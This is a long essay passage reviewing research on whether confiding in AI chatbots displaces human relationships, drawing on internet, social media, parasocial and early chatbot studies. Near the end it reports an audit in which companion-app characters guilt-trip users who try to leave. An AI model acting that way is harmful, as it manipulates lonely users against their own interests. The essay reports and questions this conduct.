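Diaries can replace some of the guessing about what people would have done without AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers went without language models and made a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one, recording the prompt they had meant to enter, how stressed they felt, and how they solved the problem instead. The same form would work for confiding, with "Whom did you tell, if anyone?" as the last question. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*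 (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks. In their written answers, 7.7% mentioned turning to others for help or company they would have sought from AI. These mentions were unprompted, so the true share may be higher.

### Outages, bans and encouragement

People's behavior when AI becomes harder or easier to reach is better evidence than their predictions of what they would do. An outage cuts off users almost at random, whatever mood they are in. Researchers could compare consenting participants' calls and messages during an outage with those from the same hours in other weeks, and helplines could check whether more people rang. A two-hour outage would probably understate how often people would turn to friends without AI, because many would just wait and others would open a rival chatbot. Services may also fail when demand is unusually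 high, and then the users cut off would not be typical.

Changes to a product can serve the same purpose. De Freitas describes research on Reddit posts from before and after Replika removed erotic roleplay, and on OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes upset users, and Replika's upset them more. But the posts record users' grief, which doesn't show whether any of them then called a friend.

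Character.AI provided a larger test when it ended open-ended chats for users under 18 on 25 November 2025, as Nolan (2025) had reported it would in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. People just under and just over 18 are much alike, so a difference in how much they talked to friends in the following months could be an effect of the ban. However, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that it was easy to sign up with a false age and that young people reportedly still got in. Comparing the two age groups would therefore underestimate the effect of losing the chatbot on a teenager, but it would fairly estimate the effect of a ban enforced this loosely, which is closer to what a legislator needs to know.

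A ban also affects people who would otherwise have confided in no one. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots, some teenagers objected that age restrictions aimed at sexual content also took away comfort and help in hard moments. Even if a ban's average effect were near zero, some teenagers could have gone back to their friends while others lost the only place where they talked.

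Researchers can also take AI away from a random group, as Zhao and colleagues did. They point out that a trial that introduces people to AI shows its effects only on new users, while removing it shows what existing users would do without it. The results may differ a good deal, because someone who has confided in a chatbot for two years may have lost touch with friends they still had when they started.

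An encouragement trial interferes less with what people do. Researchers randomly choose half of a group of users and send them a weekly message suggesting that they talk over their worries with a chatbot, but everyone stays free to do as they like. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the encouraged half average 5 personal conversations a week with AI and 11.7 with people, while the others average 3 and 12. The message led to 2 more AI conversations and 0.3 fewer human ones, so the diversion ratio is 0.3 ÷ 2, or 15%. Many people will ignore the message, but that doesn't bias the result, because the researchers compare everyone in each half, including those who ignored it.

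The calculation assumes that the message affects human conversations only through AI use. But a line such as "Had a hard day? Talk it over" might prompt some people to ring their mother, which would make AI look like less of a substitute than it is. The result also applies only to people whom a weekly message can persuade to use AI, who may be very different from people who talk to a companion every night. Because friends of the encouraged users mostly receive no message, the trial doesn't measure what happens when a whole circle of friends starts confiding in AI. To measure that, researchers would have to randomise entire schools or workplaces and survey everyone in them, including people who never use a chatbot.

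## Time taken from other people: the internet and social media

Researchers have already tried most of these methods on older technologies. Critics feared that television would keep people from each other, then the internet, then social media. Work on the last two runs from household panels in the 1990s to experiments with tens of thousands of users. The feared effect is displacement, in which a technology takes the time, the occasion or the need for contact with people. For the internet, the argument was mostly about time:

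1. A day has only so many hours, so an hour online comes out of something else.
2. Much of what it comes out of is time with friends and family.
3. Time with friends and family does people more good than the time online that replaces it.
4. So people who spend more time online end up with weaker ties and feel worse.

People sometimes scroll while waiting or watching films, but hours are finite, so some of their time online must come from other activities. In *Where Does the Time Go?*, Hall, Johnson and Ross draw two rules from research on television about which activities lose time. The first, which they call functional similarity, is that a new medium mostly displaces whatever served the same purpose. In the 1950s, television drew people away from cinemas, and children who watched it read fewer comics and listened to less radio. The second is that a new medium tends to take a little unscheduled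 time from many activities, because people can't easily cut their hours at work or school. Time with friends is often unscheduled too, so only the first rule gives a reason to think that friendships are safe, and only if people don't use the new medium for what they used friends for.

### The internet paradox

In 1995 and 1996 a team led by Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh computers and internet access, then logged their use. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more began talking less with their families at home, their social circles shrank, and they grew lonelier and more depressed. The team called this a paradox because people had used the internet largely to communicate.

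Most of the harm then faded. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, followed 208 members of the original families until early 1998, two to three years after they first went online. Heavier use was associated with rising depression in the first period but with falling depression in the second. The link with loneliness disappeared, and of the bad effects only a rise in stress remained.

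The team also tried to run an experiment. They recruited more than 400 people from households that had just bought a computer or a television, then offered a random half of the computer buyers free internet service and gave the other half $225. Within six months, 94% of the households offered free service had gone online, but so had 84% of those given the money. Because the offer made so little difference to who went online, Kraut's team compared heavier with lighter users instead. A trial of chatbots could fail in the same way, since almost anyone can open one for free. This time the heavier internet users gained larger social circles and saw more of their friends and family, although they also reported more stress and came to know less about Pittsburgh.

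Either the users or the internet could have changed between the two studies. The communication researchers Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter think it was the internet. In *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (2009), they point out that nobody in Kraut's first study had been online before it began, and few of their friends had internet access, so time online was time away from people they knew. As more friends got access and instant messaging overtook public chat rooms full of strangers, people could spend their time online with friends. The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, which fits this account. Kiesler and colleagues were more cautious because the original families had also become more experienced, and a study that follows the same people cannot separate the two changes.

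The results of a careful study of new internet users poorly predicted what happened two years later. Many chatbot trials last about four weeks, so their results may not predict long-term effects either.

### Where the hours came from

The most direct early evidence that the internet took time from friends came from time-diary studies by the political scientist Norman Nie. People are bad at estimating how often they see their friends, but in a diary they only have to account for recent hours. Nie found that adults who spent more time online spent less of it with friends. He and Sunshine Hillygus later found the loss mainly among people who went online at home and at weekends, and hardly at all among those who went online at work.

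Displacement would produce that pattern, since people see friends in the evenings and on weekends. But the same pattern could appear if people went online because their friends were away. Diaries record how people spent their time, but not why. According to Hall and colleagues, Nie later added heavy caveats to his claims.

In Kraut's second panel, television was the only home activity that declined overall as people went online, and almost all of that decline was among adults. This is another example of functional similarity, since one screen activity replaced another.

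Jeffrey Hall of the University of Kansas has tested the same premise for social media in several ways. The University of Kansas' *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact* (2018) describes two of the tests. Hall, Michael Kearney and Chong Xing first used a national panel surveyed between 2009 and 2011, when many people its members' age were joining Facebook. Taking up social media had no consistent effect on how often they went out, visited friends or talked on the phone. Hall and colleagues mention one exception in their later paper, which is that people who had adopted social media in 2009 had less direct contact in 2011. They put this down to chance, because the sample was large and they saw no such link within 2009 or in 2010. That may be right, but a slow effect would produce much the same results.

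In the other test, they texted 116 adults and students five times a day for five days and asked what they had done in the previous ten minutes. People who had been on social media were no more likely to be alone later that day. This is good evidence against displacement within a day, but we can learn little from it about friendships that fade over a year.

Hall, Johnson and Ross then randomly assigned people to carry on as normal or to give up social media for one, two, three or four weeks. Every evening for 28 days, participants recorded how they had spent their waking hours. Those who gave up social media spent the freed time mainly on browsing the internet, working, childcare, cooking and cleaning. Hall sums up what people would otherwise be doing as "Stuff you feel neutral about or wouldn't enjoy doing anyway" in the University of Kansas' *Study reveals how we spend our time during a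 social media fast* (2018).

However, the final sample was small and unrepresentative. Of the 232 people who started, 135 remained. Half were 20 or younger, and about four in five were women. Hall's team had removed 31 people who failed to stay off social media, and those may have been the people who depended on it most. Removing people after random assignment also undoes part of the benefit of randomizing.

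National trends also count against the idea that social media simply replaced face-to-face time. Hall and Dong Liu plotted face-to-face time in the United States, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021, and it fell at a similar rate in all three. The University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says* (2022) reports that the decline began well before social media. Hall suspects long working hours, and notes that when the pandemic freed people from commuting, they spent the time working. Social media therefore cannot have started the decline, but it could have kept it going after other causes weakened, and a steady trend would not reveal that. In *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (2022), Hall and Liu conclude that there is very little direct or causal evidence that social media takes face-to-face time, and that it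 most likely displaces other media.

### Stimulation

The rival to the displacement hypothesis is the stimulation hypothesis, that a technology leads to more or better contact with people. Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, tested the two against each other with a survey of 1,210 Dutch internet users aged 10 to 17. They argued that in both hypotheses, online communication changes the time teenagers spend with existing friends, which changes the quality of those friendships and, in turn, the teenagers' satisfaction with life. The hypotheses differ only over whether online communication reduces or increases time with friends.

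The teenagers spent an average of about 15 hours a week on instant messaging, and 91% of them often or always used it with existing friends. Those who messaged more also spent more time with friends in person. There was no detectable link between time with friends in person and the use of public chat rooms, where the teenagers more often talked to strangers.

The effect on well-being is tiny, though. Each link in the chain has a size in standard deviations. A teenager who messaged 1 SD more than another, about 21 hours a week, spent 0.15 SD more time with friends. Time with friends went with better friendships (0.32) and better friendships with more satisfaction (0.16), so the predicted gain along the chain is

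$$0.15 \times 0.32 \times 0.16 \approx 0.008 \text{ SD}$$

Time with friends was also directly linked to satisfaction (0.13), which adds another 0.15 × 0.13, or about 0.02. The total is under 0.03 SD, enough to move a teenager in the middle of a group of 100 by about one place. The results favored the rival hypothesis over the displacement hypothesis, but the predicted change in happiness was very small.

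The survey also asked each teenager only once. Sociable teenagers probably message more and see friends more, whether or not one causes the other, and Valkenburg and Peter acknowledged this. Such a correlation can change when other differences between teenagers are considered. *Internet Communication and Its Relation to Well-Being* (2007), their survey of 816 adolescents, first found that those who communicated more online were less happy. That link disappeared once the analysis accounted for how close the adolescents were to their friends and how much they talked to strangers.

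Studies that followed people over time support the stimulation hypothesis somewhat better. Hall and colleagues cite a German panel in which people who actively communicated on social networks had more face-to-face contact six months later. In a one-year study, Valkenburg and Peter found that teenagers who confided more online went on to have better friendships, and that this confiding accounted for the benefit of online communication. Their explanation is that people who can't see or hear each other worry less about how they come across, and so say more. About one in three adolescents could talk about personal matters better online than in person, and boys gained the most.

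### Who gains

The compensation hypothesis is that people with the fewest human ties gain the most from a technology, because it gives them company they can't get elsewhere. The rival hypothesis, usually called "rich get richer", is that people who already have friends and social skills gain the most, because they have more people to contact and know how to talk to them.

In Kraut's second panel, heavier internet use went with less loneliness and higher self-esteem among extraverts, and with the opposite among introverts. *Internet Paradox Revisited*, the team's 2002 journal article, reports a similar benefit for people with more social support, but the evidence for it is thin. In the fuller account by Kiesler and colleagues, support made a significant difference to only two outcomes, one of which was computer skill. The original Pittsburgh families also don't fit well with the idea that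 the internet helps people who are already well connected. They had unusually strong ties to begin with, and at first seemed to lose some of them through using the internet.

Valkenburg and Peter reviewed studies of adolescents and found that most supported "rich get richer", at least on who used the technology, since socially competent teenagers messaged more. But socially anxious teenagers more often preferred confiding online to confiding in person. So compensation may describe who is drawn to a technology better than who benefits from it. The people drawn to chatbots can also differ from those who benefit, and researchers have begun to test compensation there directly.

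### Paying people to leave

Deactivation experiments, which take social media away from a random group of its users, are the best way to find out what it displaces. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They were also happier, and kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended. The study is the strongest support for the displacement argument, and it conflicts with Hall's account of people turning to housework.

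Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues then ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). They paid a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They paid the others $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivating. Meta, which owns both platforms, was a partner in the study, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

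Tracking software recorded usable data on phone use for more than a quarter of the participants. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. People who left Instagram spent all 20 minutes they saved each day on other apps. At most nine minutes a day could have gone to friends, and some of those probably went to television or sleep. The 2018 experiment relied on people's own reports of their time, which may be why it found a larger shift to offline life. But Goodman and colleagues, who tracked phones, also found a larger shift, so the share of time that moves offline is still uncertain.

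The larger experiment also left people free to use Messenger and WhatsApp. It removed the feed but left most private conversation in place, so it tests the effect of scrolling better than the effect of talking to friends online.

Leaving Facebook improved mood slightly, raising an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, enough to move the middle person in a hundred up by about two places. Leaving Instagram raised the index by 0.041 SD, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. By comparison, an average psychological treatment, such as a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, improves well-being by about 0.27 SD. In an exploratory analysis, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group.

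Seven earlier experiments had found an average effect of 0.11 SD, and the largest, 0.47 SD, came from a trial of 140 people. Small trials often produce large effects by luck, and people remember those results. The same caution applies to trials of companion chatbots.

People who quit Instagram spent no extra time offline, though their mood may have improved. People can therefore feel better after quitting a technology that had not taken time from their friends, so a trial of chatbots has to measure contact with people as well as mood. Zhao and colleagues measured both when they took AI away from its users.

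Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if there had been no experiment, comparing heavy users with light users and the same people at different times. The resulting estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This casts doubt on most of the evidence above, whichever side it favours, including Kraut's panels, Nie's diaries and Hall's national survey.

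Less than 1% of the people Meta invited ended up in the study, and each participant who left the platform did so while their friends stayed. The experiments therefore did not test what would happen if a whole group of friends left together.

### Nobody at the other end

The alarming early finding about the internet faded, and the time spent on the internet and social media turned out to come largely from television and other apps. Optimists about AI could take comfort from this history, but the internet seems to have stopped harming the families Kraut studied largely because their friends joined it. Wider adoption alone won't help ChatGPT users in the same way, because a user whose friends all sign up is still talking only to ChatGPT. Early findings on AI may still reverse for some other reason, such as better design.

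Valkenburg and Peter's account of confiding applies only partly to chatbots. A shy boy may well find it easier to type something painful than to say it aloud, whether to a friend or a chatbot. But typing it to a friend also brings the two closer, because the friend learns something about him and may share a secret in return, while typing it to a chatbot does nothing for the friendship unless he later tells the friend too.

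Some researchers don't separate talking to people online from talking to chatbots. Yin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Differential pathways linking social interaction and Loneliness among university students*, surveyed 830 Chinese students and found that those who preferred online interaction were lonelier. In one question, they asked whether students in difficulty sought support "through online communication (including AI chatbots)" rather than face to face, so a student who texts her sister and a student who talks only to a chatbot would give the same answer.

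Because a chatbot isn't a person, confiding in one can also take contact away from someone who gets nothing in return. Suppose two brothers who phone each other every Sunday switch to messaging. They lose the call but still hear from each other. If one of them starts telling a chatbot about his week instead, both lose the call and only he gains anything.

People with many friends gained most from the internet partly because they had more people to message. Talking to a chatbot doesn't require another person, so it works just as well for someone with no friends. AI therefore has a better chance than the internet had of compensating for a lack of friends.

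Hours may also be the wrong thing to measure. Someone can tell a chatbot about a frightening diagnosis in ten minutes and still have the whole evening free to call a brother. If they don't call, it is probably because they no longer feel the need to, and a time diary would hardly register the change. Functional similarity is also less reassuring for chatbots than for social media. People use a feed much as they use television, so it took time from television. They confide in a chatbot for many of the reasons they confide in a friend, so by the same reasoning, confiding in friends should be among the first things it displaces, along with diaries, search engines and helplines.

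## Bonds with no person on the other side: media figures and early chatbots

The internet mostly connected people to other people, but radio and television also offered the company of performers who would never know that a particular listener existed. In 1956 the American social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl named this bond the parasocial relationship, a one-sided "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer". One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme whose host spoke to each listener as though he had just come home to her. Thousands of men wrote to propose marriage. Horton and Wohl thought that for most people such bonds existed alongside an ordinary social life. They considered a bond pathological only if it replaced that life or if the fan believed that the performer returned the feeling.

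A social surrogate eases the need for company without being a person. *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities* (Gabriel, Valenti and Young, 2016) counts favourite celebrities and characters as surrogates, along with the worlds of novels and television series, family photographs and the soup someone's mother used to make. If television characters, who can't reply, keep lonely people from calling their friends, a chatbot that replies should do so even more.

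### Social snacking

The psychologists Wendi Gardner, Cynthia Pickett and Megan Knowles introduced the term "social snacking" in 2005. It compares a student far from home rereading old letters or looking at photographs to someone with no time for lunch eating a biscuit. In *Imaginary Friends*, Butler and Pickett (2009) applied the comparison to favourite television shows. The dispute over such surrogates is largely about whether they sustain people until they can have human contact or reduce their desire for it.

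The best-known experiments are by Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009), in *Social surrogacy*. They first surveyed 701 undergraduates, who said they turned to favourite programmes when lonely and felt less lonely while watching them. Watching whatever was on did not have the same appeal or effect. In a laboratory experiment, students wrote about a conflict with someone close to them, which usually lowers mood and self-esteem and makes people feel rejected. Half then wrote about their favourite show and half about watching whatever was on. Only the second group's mood and self-esteem dropped. In another experiment, students completed word fragments such as "rej___", which could become "reject" or "rejoin". Those who had just written about a favourite show produced fewer words about rejection.

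Later tests have mostly failed to find the effect. Sacco, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *No Evidence for Social Surrogacy in Fostering Intentions to Follow Social Distancing*, had 534 American adults play an online ball game in which computer-controlled players stopped throwing the ball to half of them. Participants then wrote about a favourite show, whatever was on television, or time with their best friend. Writing about the favourite show had no restorative effect. In a dissertation study, *Can Recalling A Game with Social Surrogates Replenish Belonging?*, Naoyuki Sunami asked 359 gamers to write about a rejection and then about either a role-playing game full of characters or a game like Tetris. The two groups' sense of belonging differed by only 0.05 SD. But the Tetris group felt no less belonging after both essays than at the start, so by then there may have been no lost belonging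 left to restore.

An earlier experiment found that writing about comfort food made securely attached people less lonely after they had recalled a fight. Ong, IJzerman and Leung repeated it with 649 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore and reported no overall effect, although there was a hint of one among the Americans (*Is comfort food really good for the soul?*, 2015).

Participants in all of these tests wrote for only a few minutes, and someone who watches six episodes of a favorite series on a bad weekend may get more from it. Still, the evidence that surrogates restore a sense of belonging now rests largely on people's reports of their own habits and on early experiments that other researchers have struggled to repeat.

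### Who turns to surrogates

Gabriel and colleagues found little support in the research for early theorists' assumption that people with few friends use surrogates most, as we would expect if surrogates replaced friends. Parasocial bonds tended to go with extraversion and empathy, and several studies found no link with chronic loneliness. They conclude that surrogates supplement human relationships. Gabriel, who helped to establish the term "surrogate", has become uneasy about it because it implies a second-rate stand-in. However, *Hidden addiction*, a review of research on television, describes a study in which chronically lonely men were more likely than other men to form parasocial bonds.

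The largest study of everyday use, *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds* (Murray, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people turn to characters and celebrities as a refuge from the people around them. It combined daily diaries from 2,794 people in the United States and Britain, written during the first six months of the pandemic. People who felt hurt or rejected one day spent more time with favourite shows, books and celebrities the next, but only if they had also spent more time than usual with those close to them. Similarly, in a survey of 691 undergraduates from just before the pandemic, lonelier students turned more to their favourites in weeks when they had seen a lot of friends and family. When they had seen little of them, they turned to their favourites no more than other students did, and perhaps less.

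The effect in the diaries was tiny. On days after plenty of company, each extra point of hurt on a scale from 0 to 6 predicted about 0.009 more on a five-point scale of time. The study was not an experiment, and it is unclear whether the people who caused the hurt were the people in the house. But the pattern is a familiar one, like shutting the bedroom door after an argument and putting on an old comedy. Confiding in AI can work in the same way, as it did for Ajmani's respondent who was having trouble with their boyfriend.

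People also rank such bonds above some of their relationships with people they know. Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024), in *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, asked YouTube viewers and a broader sample of British and American adults how well different people could do things such as cheer them up when they were sad. Close friends and relatives came first, followed by a favourite YouTuber or character, then acquaintances they knew in person. In the broader sample, 52% of the 1,087 people screened had at least one strong parasocial bond. The ratings measure what people believe would help, and the researchers did not test whether it does. If people act on this belief, media figures will take the place of acquaintances first, as Mario Small's work also suggests.

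People who are drawn to a surrogate also do not always benefit from it. In two studies that Gabriel and colleagues describe, people who had lived through trauma were more interested in surrogates when lonely, and interest rose with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Thinking about a surrogate made trauma survivors without PTSD feel more connected to others, but it made those with PTSD, who had been the most interested, feel worse.

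### The signal argument

Horton and Wohl worried about bonds that replace a social life, but they didn't explain how a voice on the radio could do that. One explanation has since become a leading argument against AI companions:

1. Loneliness is a drive, like hunger.
2. Like hunger, it pushes people to go and get what they lack, which is company.
3. A surrogate quiets the drive without supplying company.
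4. So people who have a surrogate seek company less.

The idea of loneliness as a drive comes from the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who argued that it evolved because people who felt pain when cut off from their group went back to it and were more likely to survive. Paul Bloom, a psychologist who had joined Inzlicht in praising empathic AI, applied the idea to chatbots in a 2025 essay in *The New Yorker*. He argued that loneliness also prompts people to correct their behavior. A man whose friends have stopped calling may wonder whether he has become boring, but he has less reason to wonder if a chatbot always seems interested in him.

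Some direct evidence supports the comparison with hunger. In 2020 Livia Tomova and colleagues published an experiment in which 40 people spent ten hours alone without their phones and, on another day, ten hours without food. After the isolation, pictures of people enjoying each other's company set off activity in a midbrain region involved in craving, much as pictures of food did after the fast. But hunger tracks something physical, while loneliness depends on how much company a person wants. A woman who moves from a crowded family house to a quiet flat may feel lonely even if she has more friends than her contented neighbour. If she uses a chatbot for comfort until she gets used to the flat, she may lose nothing by it.

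Loneliness pushes people towards company mainly when it is short-lived. After a rejection, people often try harder with new acquaintances. Cacioppo himself argued that loneliness that lasts for years can do the opposite. Chronically lonely people watch for signs of rejection, read coolness into neutral behaviour and become guarded, which puts others off. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* likewise links loneliness to distrust and withdrawal in face-to-face contact. In Tomova's experiment, people who had felt lonely for months beforehand craved company less after their day alone than people with fuller social lives.

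The argument requires loneliness to push people toward others, but in someone who finds people threatening it has already stopped doing so, and relieving it might even help. A 2011 review of loneliness programmes, which Cacioppo co-wrote, found that those addressing people's fearful expectations of others did more good than those offering more company. But comfort can also make withdrawal easier to bear. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* (Grohol, 2026) draws on research about the internet to show that some lonely people use digital contact as a bridge back to others, while some who find people threatening use it to avoid them and become more isolated.

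Some surrogates relieve loneliness better than others. The failed replications suggest that thinking about a television show hardly helps. Talking with a chatbot probably does, at least for a while. De Freitas describes relief that returned with each day's use over a week but did not build up from one session to the next. To show how flexibly people meet their needs, Gabriel and colleagues point out that people have chewed coca leaves to suppress hunger when food was short. The example also illustrates a worry about chatbots, that they may ease loneliness without meeting the need behind it. The leaves help someone through a hard day, but a person who relied on them would starve. The comparison is too harsh on chatbots, though, if being listened to is itself part of what lonely people need, because a chatbot would then meet a little of that need.

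The last step, that a weaker drive for company leads people to spend less time with others, has had one fairly direct test. In the summer of 2020, Sacco and colleagues wanted to keep people at home. They expected that people who had been excluded by other players in a game would be less inclined to break social distancing rules, for example by meeting friends, if they had just thought about a favourite show. Thinking about the show made no difference overall. In an exploratory analysis, excluded participants who were middle-aged or older reported a stronger intention to break the rules after writing about the show. But the show had not restored participants' sense of belonging, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a surrogate does. Murray and colleagues also found that time with favourite characters on a hurtful day did not predict how much time people spent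 with those close to them the next day.

The argument is most convincing for someone who is mildly lonely and has friends to call, because the loneliness might have been enough to make them do it. It is weakest for people whose loneliness has already made them withdraw, and for those who have no one to call. Bloom himself would not withhold AI company from people who are unlikely to find any other, such as some people with dementia.

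### From ELIZA to Replika

Television is a poor test of the signal argument because viewers can't tell a character anything. People have been able to tell things to computers since 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a program called ELIZA. Its most famous version imitated a therapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. The program searched each sentence for a keyword, broke the sentence up around it, swapped "I" for "you" and fitted the pieces into a ready-made phrase. Someone who typed "I am unhappy" might get back a question about how long they had been unhappy. If the program found no keyword, it replied with something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

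Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He was disturbed that such a simple program could have this effect. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby was more optimistic about a similar program, and predicted in the same year that one computer might treat several hundred patients an hour. Neither had measured whether confiding in such programs helped people.

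In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, 98 students chatted online for 25 minutes about either their feelings or plain facts, with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. Talking about feelings helped them more than talking about facts, and the benefit was as large when they thought the partner was a chatbot. But the partner was always a person. The experiment shows that believing no person is there doesn't reduce the benefit of confiding, provided the replies are as good as a person's, which no chatbot's could have been in 2018.

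Believing that no person is on the other side may even help people open up. Gale Lucas and colleagues found in 2014 that people who thought a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than people who thought someone was operating it. This supports the view that embarrassment is a large part of what makes confiding hard. It also means that some of what people tell a chatbot would otherwise have gone unsaid, which is an argument that chatbots add to human confidants.

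A 2017 trial compared Woebot, a chatbot that taught exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy through mostly scripted chats, with an electronic book on depression in seventy young adults. After two weeks, the Woebot group's depression scores had fallen and the book group's had not, a difference of about 0.44 SD. The trial was small, and one of the three researchers had founded the company that made Woebot. They didn't ask whether participants had talked to their friends more or less, so the result is relevant to whether confiding in software helps people, but not to whether it replaces confiding in friends.

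In a 2021 study of whether people could become friends with a chatbot, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had 118 people talk to Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Mitsuku was a prize-winning chatbot that ran on hand-written rules. Friendships between people usually deepen over the first few conversations, but participants' liking for Mitsuku, sense of intimacy and willingness to reveal things about themselves all fell over the study. The novelty had worn off, and Mitsuku could not build on what someone had told it the week before.

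Studies of Replika from the same years describe bonds that grew. Vivian Ta and colleagues analysed 1,854 app-store reviews and written answers from 66 users, and found that people valued Replika for company, encouragement and a place to talk without judgement. Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 people who considered Replika a friend. Most had started out of curiosity, had come to trust it and now told it personal things, though some hid it from others for fear of ridicule. Replika was better at conversation than Mitsuku, but the larger difference is probably in who took part, since Croes and Antheunis asked people to talk to a chatbot whether or not they liked it, while Skjuve and colleagues interviewed only people who considered Replika a friend.

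Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) asked 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month how it had affected their relationships with people. The survey took place in late 2021, when Replika ran partly on a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. About 90% of the students were lonely by the researchers' measure, though many also felt well supported. About 23% said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, and about 8% said that it had displaced them. Most of the rest had noticed neither effect.

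That ratio is weak evidence, though defenders of companion apps often cite it. The survey left out students who had tried Replika and given it up within weeks. Those who took part had to judge what their friendships would have been like without the app, and people don't easily notice that they have gradually stopped calling a friend. The ratio also compares numbers of people, not conversations. If 23 people each gained one conversation a month with a friend and 8 people each lost one a week, the group would gain 23 conversations a month and lose more than 30.

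Maples's other well-known figure is harder to dismiss. Thirty students, or 3%, said without prompting that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Some of them might have survived without it, and the survey reached only people who were alive and still using the app, so it provides no way to weigh their accounts against cases in which a chatbot made things worse. But the students were describing something that had happened to them, which takes less guesswork than estimating the app's effect on their friendships. Even if only a few were right, the benefit is large for a cheap app.

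### A partner that answers and needs nothing

The main difference between a chatbot and a television character is that the chatbot responds to what the person says. A favourite comedy may calm someone after bad news, but a chatbot can also meet their need to talk about it. The research on television therefore probably understates how far chatbots could replace human confidants.

Television also gives people something to share. Gabriel and colleagues describe studies in which couples with few friends in common felt closer if they often watched shows or films together, and friends could discuss a character at work. Few people would want to share a conversation with ChatGPT about their marriage in the same way.

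Unlike a friend, a chatbot needs nothing from the person who confides in it. A friend who listens to someone's troubles in March may need a lift to the hospital in May. Such needs are a burden, but they also give each person a reason to call and a chance to be useful. Even a dog, which can't reply, needs walks that take its owner out among other dog owners. Someone can confide in a chatbot for years without having to think about anyone else's needs.

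Companion apps can imitate need, however. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which had characters that put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave, for example by making them feel guilty for neglecting the character. De Freitas thinks this could replace human contact in a different way from comfort. People have an urge to look after others as well as to seek care, and someone who looks after a character that seems to miss them may feel less urge to look after a real person. Older people who have lost a spouse or a pet might be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to look after. Nobody has tested this yet. If it is right, then among users who take equal comfort in their chatbot, those who feel most responsible for it should be the ones who drift from their friends.

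### Attachment and the secure base

The most hopeful account of these bonds comes from attachment theory, which began with the British psychiatrist John Bowlby's work on infants and their carers. A toddler in a park wanders off, glances back at her father and wanders further. She can explore because he is there, and attachment theorists call this having a secure base. If a chatbot could be a secure base for adults, having it to come back to would help them go out among people more, and AI would add to their human confidants.

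De Freitas argues that companion users show all four signs of attachment. They keep the companion close, grieve when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and use it as a secure base. The evidence for the first three is reasonable. Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship, including those with strangers.

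De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than students who received no help, but other regular social contact might have done as much. In a survey of American teenagers, 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions, but this doesn't show that they then socialised more. In another study, people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people, but they were judging that effect themselves.

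A sceptic could reply that none of this amounts to true attachment. Grief over a changed app is weak evidence of it, because television viewers also grieve when a series ends or a character dies. Lotun and colleagues found that after writing about being hurt by someone close, people with high self-esteem rated their favourite YouTuber as more responsive to their needs but felt no closer to the YouTuber, though they would typically feel closer to a partner. Bonds with chatbots might differ, because chatbots do respond. To show full attachment, researchers would need to observe what users do under stress, whether they insist on that particular companion when another is available, and whether having it makes them bolder with people.

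Both positions can be partly right, since a small group of devoted Replika users may be attached in a way that most people who confide in AI are not. Most confiding happens with general-purpose assistants, where attachment seems rare. But even without feeling attached to ChatGPT, a person can tell it something instead of telling a friend.

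## Helplines: confiding in a stranger

Telephone helplines are the closest precedent for confiding in a chatbot. People can call at almost any hour without giving their name. The listener is a person, but one who knows nobody in the caller's life and will probably never speak to the caller again.

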